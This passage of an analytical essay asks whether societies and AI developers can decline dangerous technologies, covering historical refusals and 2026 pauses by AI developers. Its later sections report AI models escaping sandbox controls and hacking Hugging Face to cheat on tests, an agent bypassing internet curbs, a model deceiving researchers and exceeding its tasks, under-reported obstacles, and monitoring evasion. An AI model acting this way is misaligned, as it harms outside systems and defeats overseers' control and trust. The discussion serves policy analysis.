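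Such a surveillance system could take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. This would give the world a full option to decline, since it could stop a technology if it had to. But whoever controlled the system could also switch it on for other purposes, and Bostrom acknowledges the risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He does not say whether, overall, the protection would be worth this risk.

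### The case for open societies

Defenders of Enlightenment values, meaning political liberty and free inquiry, reply that the urn is misleading because a ball's colour can depend on which balls were drawn before it. An engineered virus is less dangerous to a society that can make vaccines quickly and clean the air in its buildings. If most dangers have several possible antidotes, a society with many independent researchers is more likely to find one in time, and faster progress shortens the period when it faces the danger without an antidote.

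They also argue that a world government with total surveillance could itself be a catastrophe. States have killed or starved millions of their own citizens, and a global state would have no rivals, and its citizens would have nowhere to flee. Its mistakes about which research to forbid would affect everyone. Bans can also fail to stop the most dangerous actors. A ban on cheaper uranium enrichment, for example, would stop law-abiding power companies but might not stop a government that wanted a bomb.

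The objection to world surveillance is strong, and Bostrom concedes much of it. The argument from antidotes depends on timing, because a vaccine helps only if enough people survive until somebody has made and distributed it. The argument also assumes that an antidote exists. If attack remains easier than defence however far technology advances, more research would not remove the attacker's advantage.

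### How the option decays

A new technology is easiest to refuse when only a few organisations can build it. That number usually grows as equipment gets cheaper and knowledge spreads. Bostrom suggests that if a dangerous biological technique at first needed specialised laboratories, carefully screening their staff could reduce the risk for a few years. Screening would achieve little once an average person could use the technique.

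As more people gain the capability, it also becomes more likely that one of them cannot be deterred. If one person in a million would use a technology to cause mass destruction, a group of 10,000 specialists has only about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, while a group of a million has a 63 per cent chance.

The next table shows how quickly the option to decline or delay a technology can decay. The assumptions are that two actors can build the technology in the first year and that each actor able to build it has an independent 1 per cent chance of going ahead in any year.

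| Length of refusal | Always two actors | Number doubles every two years | Number doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 18% | 46% |
| 10 years | 18% | 71% | Almost 100% |

These are the chances that somebody has gone ahead by the end of the period. An actor that declines this year will probably decline next year too, so the true chances may be lower. But new actors keep arriving who have not yet made the decision.

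AI can spread in two main ways. First, a developer may release an open model by publishing its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Second, better training methods and cheaper chips reduce the cost of reaching a given level of capability from scratch.

Suppose that training a dangerous system costs $1 billion today. If the cost halves every year, it will be about $31 million in five years and $1 million in ten. If it halves every six months, it will reach $1 million in five years. These rates are illustrative. People who disagree by a factor of two about how fast costs fall therefore disagree by the same factor about how long a refusal by the richest developers could last.

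The gap between open and closed models sets a similar limit. If open developers are a year behind and the leading companies all refuse to pass a certain level, an open developer could pass it about a year after the leaders would have. The delay could be longer if open developers depend on the leaders' published methods, because they would have less to copy once the leaders stopped. Limits on training hardware, which a later section covers, are one way to lengthen the delay.

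Falling costs help early developers as well as reckless newcomers. By the time a capability is cheap, the early developers may have stronger systems that can defend against it. Losing the option to decline a technology is most serious when the technology becomes cheap before anyone has found a defence.

### Can humanity choose its future?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks whether competition could prevent collective choice altogether. In an "evolutionary future", competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Agriculture may be a precedent. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farming societies tended to win conflicts over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, so a band could not preserve its way of life just by refusing to farm.

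Modern countries often seem to resist competitive pressure. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions may make these countries less competitive. Assadi warns that this freedom might not last. People today are unusually rich, and technology changes so fast that competition has little time to eliminate practices that put countries at a disadvantage, but both conditions could end.

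Assadi describes three things that could restore choice. A world government could ban a practice that competition would otherwise force on everyone. States could also coordinate without one, as they did to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Future treaties might require members to deposit money that they would lose if they cheated, or use jointly built machines to enforce the terms. Finally, defence might become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors, as the people of the Andaman Islands could before ships reached them.

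If an evolutionary future is inevitable without a world government, strong coordination or strong defence, it is at least as likely as the absence of all three. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance of no world government, a 70 per cent chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 70 per cent chance of no strong defence if both are absent. The chance that all three are absent is then 34 per cent. That figure falls below 1 per cent if each chance is only about 20 per cent. Assadi does not endorse any particular estimate, but concludes that ruling this future out would be a serious mistake.

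World government or coordination would restore societies' ability to decline a technology together, while strong defence would let each society decline on its own. For existential risk, though, the defence would have to protect against accidents as well as military attack. A country with impregnable borders could safely decline a technology that makes its rivals richer, but its borders would not protect it if a rival's AI or engineered virus threatened everyone.

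Assadi is also cautious about trying to create these conditions. If the argument is right about how strongly competition shapes history, deliberate efforts may achieve little, and a world government could become a tyranny with no outside society to show its subjects a better way to live.

### Choosing the order of technologies

If people cannot refuse a technology forever, they may still be able to influence which other technologies arrive before it. Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Bostrom argues that this can help even if every possible technology will arrive eventually.

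Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and a defence against it in twenty, with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year between. The total risk is about 18 per cent. Delaying the danger by five years, or bringing the defence forward by five, reduces it to about 10 per cent. Doing both makes the two arrive at the same time. Doubling the speed of all research would also cut the risk to about 10 per cent, as defenders of open societies expect, but it would leave only five years to prepare for the danger instead of ten.

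For this to work, people need some idea of which technologies are dangerous before they develop them. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, that would show in advance which ones are dangerous. Some cases are already fairly clear. Bostrom advises researchers not to work on biological weapons, or on using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bombs easier to build, and favours work on detecting disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes. Others are harder, because a cheaper way to make vaccines might also make it easier to produce a dangerous virus.

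When many actors are involved, protective research has one advantage over refusal, because a single laboratory can develop a defence, while slowing a dangerous technology requires nearly everyone to hold back. If ten laboratories each have an independent 5 per cent chance of finding a defence, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent. The dangerous technology is hard to stop for the same reason, since at those odds the chance that at least one of ten actors goes ahead with it is also about 40 per cent.

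## Have societies and companies actually declined dangerous technologies?

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture implies that refusals will fail in the end, and Tan's model assumes that if one country holds back, its rival will go ahead. Past decisions about dangerous technologies give some evidence on both claims. For each decision, it helps to ask who could decline, what they gave up by declining, whether others could go ahead anyway, how long the refusal lasted and what ended it.

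These historical cases are well known, and in most of them experts feared very large or irreversible harm. Human cloning posed no such threat, but it belongs here because people have refused it for decades. The list includes two cases in which people went ahead, because a list of only successful refusals would make restraint look easier than it is. It is still biased towards recorded decisions, since historians will probably never hear of a scientist who quietly drops a dangerous idea.

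### The first atomic bomb

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer and other physicists met at Berkeley to plan an American atomic bomb. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might set off nuclear fusion in the air or the oceans. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to see Arthur Compton, who oversaw the research. Hans Bethe checked the calculations and found that the reaction would lose energy too quickly to sustain itself. The project continued, and the first test took place in July 1945.

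The writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the atomic bomb project if the chance of destroying the world had been above about three in a million. Bethe objected that there had never been any such chance. Counting only the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive, a three-in-a-million chance is an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, which is small compared with the war's death toll. Somebody who also counted future generations would find Compton's limit far too high.

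Because the calculation was reassuring, nobody knows what the project's leaders would have done if it hadn't been. They feared that Germany was also building a bomb, so stopping could have seemed very dangerous. Their confidence also depended on having thought of everything. In 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so because its designers had overlooked a reaction in the fuel.

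One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Thousands of others carried on, so his departure did not stop the bomb from being built.

### Messages to extraterrestrials

Astronomers sent a powerful radio message into space from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico in 1974, and other groups have sent messages since, mostly from Ukraine and Norway. Critics worry that a hostile civilisation might receive one. In 2015 a group of scientists and entrepreneurs called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more. Two years later, an organisation devoted to such messages sent one from Norway to a planetary system about 12 light years away.

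Hardly anyone would lose much by waiting, but no law prohibits the owner of a strong transmitter from transmitting. This is close to a pure case of the unilateralist's curse.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join genes from one organism to the DNA of another. Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can cause tumours in rodents, and when colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments.

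About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Researchers would still avoid the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued its own rules in 1976. It relaxed them within a few years, after many experiments had gone ahead without the accidents people had feared.

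Berg later said researchers everywhere had observed the pause. That was easier because few laboratories could do the work, and their scientists depended on public grants and each other's good opinion. Nobody was making money from the technique yet, and Genentech, one of the first companies to do so, didn't open until 1976. The pause also required something people could achieve within months, an agreement on how to do the experiments safely.

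### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, took effect in 1975. The United States gave up little of military value, because it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had a selfish reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries could use against it.

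The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and joined it, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after senior scientists began defecting in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. One defector, Ken Alibek, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed that the Americans had ended their own programme.

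The convention had no inspectors. Someone judging it in 1980 could easily have counted it as a successful joint refusal, so there may also be secret programmes behind other refusals that look successful today.

### Human cloning and mirror bacteria

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many countries have since banned the creation of cloned babies, although the United States has no federal ban. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Chinese researchers reported in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so biology may not be the main obstacle to cloning humans.

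People give up little by refusing to clone humans. Infertile couples have other treatments, most attempts at cloning fail, and a doctor who tried it would risk harming the child. A related refusal, to create babies from gene-edited embryos, did fail. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, although most experts thought it was much too early to try. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, but by then the twins were more than a year old.

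Scientists have also asked one another not to build mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, but life uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the other. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria were safe. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror life.

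They thought nobody could build a mirror bacterium for at least ten years, so the refusal came before anyone had a product or career to lose. Drug companies can also make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. These conditions make refusal easier, but the request has not yet been tested on a laboratory that is able and eager to go ahead.

| Case | Who could decline | Cost of declining | Could others go ahead? | How long people refused | What ended it |
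|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | US government and project leaders | Possibly high, in wartime | Germany might have | They did not | No refusal to end |
| Messages to extraterrestrials | Anyone with a strong transmitter | Very low | Yes | Never universal | Some groups kept sending |
| Recombinant DNA | A small number of laboratories | Some months of research | Yes, but few could | About seven months | Agreed safety rules |
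| Biological weapons | Governments | Low for the United States | Yes, in secret | US: since 1969; USSR: never | US refusal continues |
| Human cloning | Clinics and governments | Low | Yes, in some countries | Since 1997 | Still in force |
| Mirror bacteria | Researchers and funders | Low so far | Not yet | Since 2024 | Still in force |

### Why cheap refusals teach little about costly ones

Most of the refusals that lasted required societies to give up little. The historical record is about what we would expect if societies refused only the technologies they did not much want, so it is weak evidence of whether they would refuse one that was expected to bring enormous wealth or military power.

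Some refusals have required a greater sacrifice. Sweden had the industry to build nuclear weapons and worked towards them in the 1950s and 1960s, with the Soviet Union just across the Baltic. It gave up the effort and signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. But Sweden could reasonably hope that the United States would help to defend it, and its decision did not make other countries' bombs more dangerous. A country that declines AGI may have no protector, and it would still be in danger if a rival's AGI went wrong.

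Asilomar may be the most useful precedent for a developer, because researchers stopped work they wanted to do and resumed it under better rules. It shows that people can delay a technology without intending to reject it permanently. It is weaker evidence about competing companies, which have to satisfy investors and, unlike the researchers, do not need their rivals' good opinion to get funding.

### Do researchers assume that technology cannot be stopped?

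In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the study of existential risk assumes technological determinism, the view that technologies will arrive whatever people decide. Researchers who assume this will look for ways to steer or survive a dangerous technology and seldom ask whether societies could stop it.

The criticism applies to Tan's assumption about rivals and to Binder's model, in which the planner always launches eventually. It applies less to Bostrom, because he advises researchers to avoid some lines of work altogether.

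The historical cases count against the strong determinist view that people soon build whatever they can. They cannot refute Bostrom's conjecture, because the longest refusal among them, the American one, has lasted only 57 years.

Belief in determinism can also be self-fulfilling. In the example based on Tan's model, a country should hold back if it thinks its restraint has at least a 35 per cent chance of stopping the technology. If the real chance were 50 per cent but both countries had read that it was zero, both would deploy, and historians would later conclude that deployment had been inevitable.

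### Promises to pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

No leading developer agreed to pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but that was already the company's plan. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. By the following spring, Google and Anthropic had both released models that rivalled GPT-4. The letter had asked for a pause that included all the key developers, with governments stepping in if the companies would not act, but nobody had created the means to carry out such a pause.

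In September 2023, Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, even if its safeguards were inadequate.

The original pledge applied whether or not a pause would stop anyone else. The new policy in effect takes into account how likely a pause is to stop others, since a company without a lead can expect others to reach the same point soon. That makes the policy easier to keep, but it gives the least protection in a close race, when Armstrong and colleagues expect teams to skimp most on safety.

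Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

This is partly reasonable, because one company's safeguards achieve less once a similar system is available without them. But if several developers adopted the same rule, the least careful one could loosen the requirements for the others. If the danger comes from accidents, two developers with equally dangerous systems also do more harm than one, because each can cause an accident.

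### The Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 tested these policies. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models, running with fewer safeguards than its public products have, could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped the controls that kept them off the internet and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, largely to find ways of cheating on the tests. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the models had also hacked four other services.

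OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the tests. In late May, one of its teams saw AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, gaining forbidden internet access. On 5 July the company opened a security investigation into a related failure, made some repairs and restarted the tests. OpenAI says the leaders handling the investigation did not know how much the agents had been communicating with each other. The main break-in began about a week later, and OpenAI connected it to its own models only on 20 July. The company could have stopped the tests at any time, but the people with the authority to do so did not know they should.

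OpenAI had recently used that authority in a smaller case. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

### The pause in August

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a more limited version fairly quickly. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this on 18 August and said that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

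On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. As Axios noted in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the company to slow down until it had the right safeguards.

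OpenAI said the pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models used. The monitoring continues to use computing power after the pause ends. But much of the company's work continued during the pause, including smaller training runs and, Fortune reported, work on products for customers.

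OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its new requirements in place. The hold lasted 39 days if it began when OpenAI discovered its role in the attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that Astra was indeed at the Critical level but that its safeguards were good enough for release. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. On 3 September, 27 days after pausing some of the work on Astra, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

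OpenAI reported improvements in that time. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into forbidden systems 56 per cent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards. OpenAI says Astra never tried. The company designed and ran these tests itself, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

### Anthropic's partial pauses

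Anthropic at first saw less need to stop than OpenAI did. On 14 August, it said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios called this a reversal of the two companies' usual roles.

Anthropic then disclosed, on 31 August, that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside organisations and paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described the company as the second leading developer to reveal such a pause. Anthropic had not stopped training in general, and it acted six months after giving up its pledge to pause. The pause shows that a company can decline some work without a formal promise, but without one, outsiders have no standard for judging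 when it should have stopped.

### September and after

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got round restrictions meant to keep it off the internet during training. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company also decided never to resume training the model involved.

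This was broader than the August pause, but the agent's escape exposed a weakness in OpenAI's ability to stop a run. The run should have halted automatically but did not. According to Press Trust of India, staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August OpenAI had said that for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If this alert was one of those, staff took about five times as long.

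OpenAI's pause in training its latest models became public on 25 September, within hours of the company disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days for the pause, counted from the escape on 20 September. The broader pause began later, so it may have lasted as little as six days.

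During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, moved training into environments without internet access. The pause had some quasi-option value because it revealed dangers that OpenAI could fix before resuming.

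Outsiders had little chance to check the result. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training about three weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

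### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October and was supposed to be much better at working without human help. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying that the model fell short at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

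OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have appeared. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises Astra as a frontier model for the hardest projects. Bloomberg noted that the release came days before Anthropic was due to go public.

It is unclear how far GPT-6.2 solved the problems that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety document for the new model. According to that document, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also better at evading monitoring in some tests. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, the September model, so GPT-6.2 could still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1.

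It was also the first model OpenAI released that reached the "High" level in its framework for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had therefore refused one model but not the more capable systems that followed it.

| Case | Who could decline | Cost of declining | Could others go ahead? | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | All leading developers | Six months or more of progress | Yes | No pause | No developer agreed |
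| Anthropic's pledge | Anthropic | Possibly its place in the race | Yes | In force for 29 months | Anthropic changed its policy |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | OpenAI | Delayed research, extra monitoring | Yes | Two weeks; up to 39 days for the largest run | New security requirements |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Anthropic | Some delayed training and tests | Yes | Several weeks | Anthropic's own decision |
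| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | Almost all work on its best models | Yes | 11 days at most | Repairs and new tests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | A missed release | Yes | Permanent for that model | A successor replaced it |

### Can AI developers decline?

There is a good case that societies and companies can decline dangerous technologies. OpenAI stopped valuable work twice in three months, although no law required it to and its rivals had not promised to do the same. The two pauses covered about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. OpenAI also abandoned one model in training and withheld another that was nearly ready to sell. In its August and September posts on Astra, it did not invoke the provision for relaxing safeguards because of a rival.

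These decisions mostly concerned dangers OpenAI could remove by itself. If its agents might escape during training, stopping the training removes that danger completely, whatever anyone else does. But a pause at OpenAI does little to stop other companies from building equally capable systems. OpenAI expected many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, on the need to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere.

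The pauses were also short. In Bostrom's central case, ordinary safety research cuts a 50 per cent risk by a tenth each year, so two weeks of it would lower the risk by only about 0.2 percentage points. At 70 per cent a year, the fastest rate in his scenarios, two weeks would lower it by about 2.3 points. A short pause can be worth much more if it fixes a specific fault that would otherwise have caused a disaster, and OpenAI found several faults. It would do little for a problem that took years to solve.

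The evidence so far fits the more limited conclusion that developers can briefly pause some of their work. Every pause ended once the company judged that it had done enough, and no leading developer gave up a level of capability that it expected its rivals to reach. None has tested whether it could do so for a year while competitors released better products. A company might stop for longer if it found a danger it could not fix, but by then it might also have more to lose.

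### Did the attack slow the race?

Tan expects that a limited AI disaster would not by itself slow a race, even if it made everyone more worried about a worse disaster. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world and slowed some of its own work afterwards, which at first sight counts against Tan's prediction.

But the catastrophe in Tan's model harms both competitors equally, whereas this attack hurt OpenAI more than its rivals, because OpenAI had to rebuild its research systems and explain itself to the public. OpenAI's pause is therefore consistent with Tan's case for making the developer that is responsible for the harm pay.

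On Tan's account, it would be more surprising if the attack had slowed developers that did not cause it. Anthropic's partial pauses may not be an example, because Anthropic had also found that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and it may have been responding to those accidents. We also cannot attribute all of OpenAI's delay to the attack. Axios reported that the company insisted its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack, and Astra's abilities would have required some delay anyway.

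Releases did not slow for long. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two smaller models later that month and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, all within 11 weeks. Tan's model applies most directly to governments. President Donald Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. According to Condon, he then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there.

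The attack contributed to a change in what the companies said they wanted. By late September the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development. Each company could already pause parts of its own work, but neither could make the other do the same.

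## How could rivals hold an ability to stop together, and at what cost?

In 2026, several groups proposed ways for rivals to stop AI development together. Some want a pause soon, while others want only the ability to pause and would leave the decision for later. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree to build that ability, because building it does not commit anyone to using it.

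### What is it worth to prepare?

In the running example, the safety test was worth 30.5 to a government whose refusal was certain to stop the technology. Suppose instead that a refusal stops the technology only with probability q, the stopping probability, and that otherwise a rival launches it with the same results. The test is then worth q × 30.5, which is about 3 if q is 10 per cent and about 18 if q is 60 per cent.

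Preparation that raises the stopping probability from 10 to 60 per cent is therefore worth about 15, half of 30.5. This is an upper limit, because preparing costs something and a government might ignore the test or misuse its new powers. The government would need to stop only after a failed test, which happens 13.5 per cent of the time, so it would usually pay for an ability it didn't use.

Preparation is worth more when the danger is greater. If the initial chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a government that has the test and can reliably refuse has an expected value of 61, compared with −10 if it has to go ahead. The same preparation is then worth up to about 35.

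To make stopping more likely, rivals have to agree on what would trigger a stop, and each needs a way to check that the others have complied. They also need a way to restrain countries and companies outside the agreement, and a rule for starting again.

### Preparing without stopping

In June 2026, Anthropic called for the leading AI developers to set up a way to slow or pause training of their most capable models together. According to Fudan University, the aim was to give safety researchers and institutions time to catch up. Anthropic thought a pause by one developer would achieve much less, and planned to discuss the options with governments, scientists, civil society groups and competitors.

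On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack a week earlier. Altman said that developers might have to slow down so that society could prepare for new capabilities, as quoted in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

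The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined the letter's argument, which it summarised as three claims: AI companies were close to fully automating their own research, this would be dangerous, and an ability to slow down would be a good response. IFP found evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but was less sure how much automation would speed up AI or how severe the risks would be. It was also unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm.

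IFP still recommended preparing. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues looked for measures that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never became dangerous. The measures also could not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that somebody could easily misuse. Their recommendations include making automated research more visible to the government and developing technology that would let countries check on each other without trusting each other. If automated research passed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work to safety and to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

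In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make a broader case for preparing governments to act on AI without yet restricting it. They would require companies to report on their systems, protect employees who reveal dangers, share information between allied governments, and let regulators update legal definitions as the technology changes. They think governments should spend almost without limit on such measures, because AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A measure could be worthwhile even if it had a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing.

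This is a good argument for spending more, but national preparation may be worth little if rivals carry on. Winter and Bullock themselves doubt that restricting AI in democracies would reduce the risk of catastrophe, since authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research. National preparation is worth more if it also helps countries stop together, for instance by giving each reliable information about the others.

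### Slowing down by a few months

Amodei proposed three steps in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Independent monitors would check safety at AI companies. The industry would coordinate to slow down, with democracies setting safety standards. Governments would look for ways to make Chinese developers comply. The L.A. Times reported in *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) that Anthropic immediately committed to the monitors and that OpenAI said it would follow.

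Amodei added more detail in a second essay on 30 November. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes its main proposals. A developer that built a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait, and the government could also block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. But Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

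Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group used its own model of AI progress to estimate how much time different measures would gain.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait for every improved model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
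| 14 days' wait, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. In the same model, delaying a pretraining run (the first stage of training) by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued. Pausing one part of the work can therefore look like a much longer delay than it is.

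Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one way to enforce a temporary pause, which is to make companies use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training.

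### When should a stop begin?

According to Semafor, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* calls for the United States and China to suspend advanced AI research temporarily while the industry prepares to develop it safely. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, arguing that people can enjoy the benefits of growth only if they avoid the risks.

In the timetable in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. A pause triggered by that level of capability would come late, as Bostrom prefers, but the countries would have to keep control of increasingly dangerous systems until then.

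OpenAI's Pachocki has suggested that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity score until they can understand and monitor AI to an agreed standard. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word in a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words, and better models score lower.

Pachocki acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements made after pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that developers could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would do badly on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They support perplexity limits only as one measure among several.

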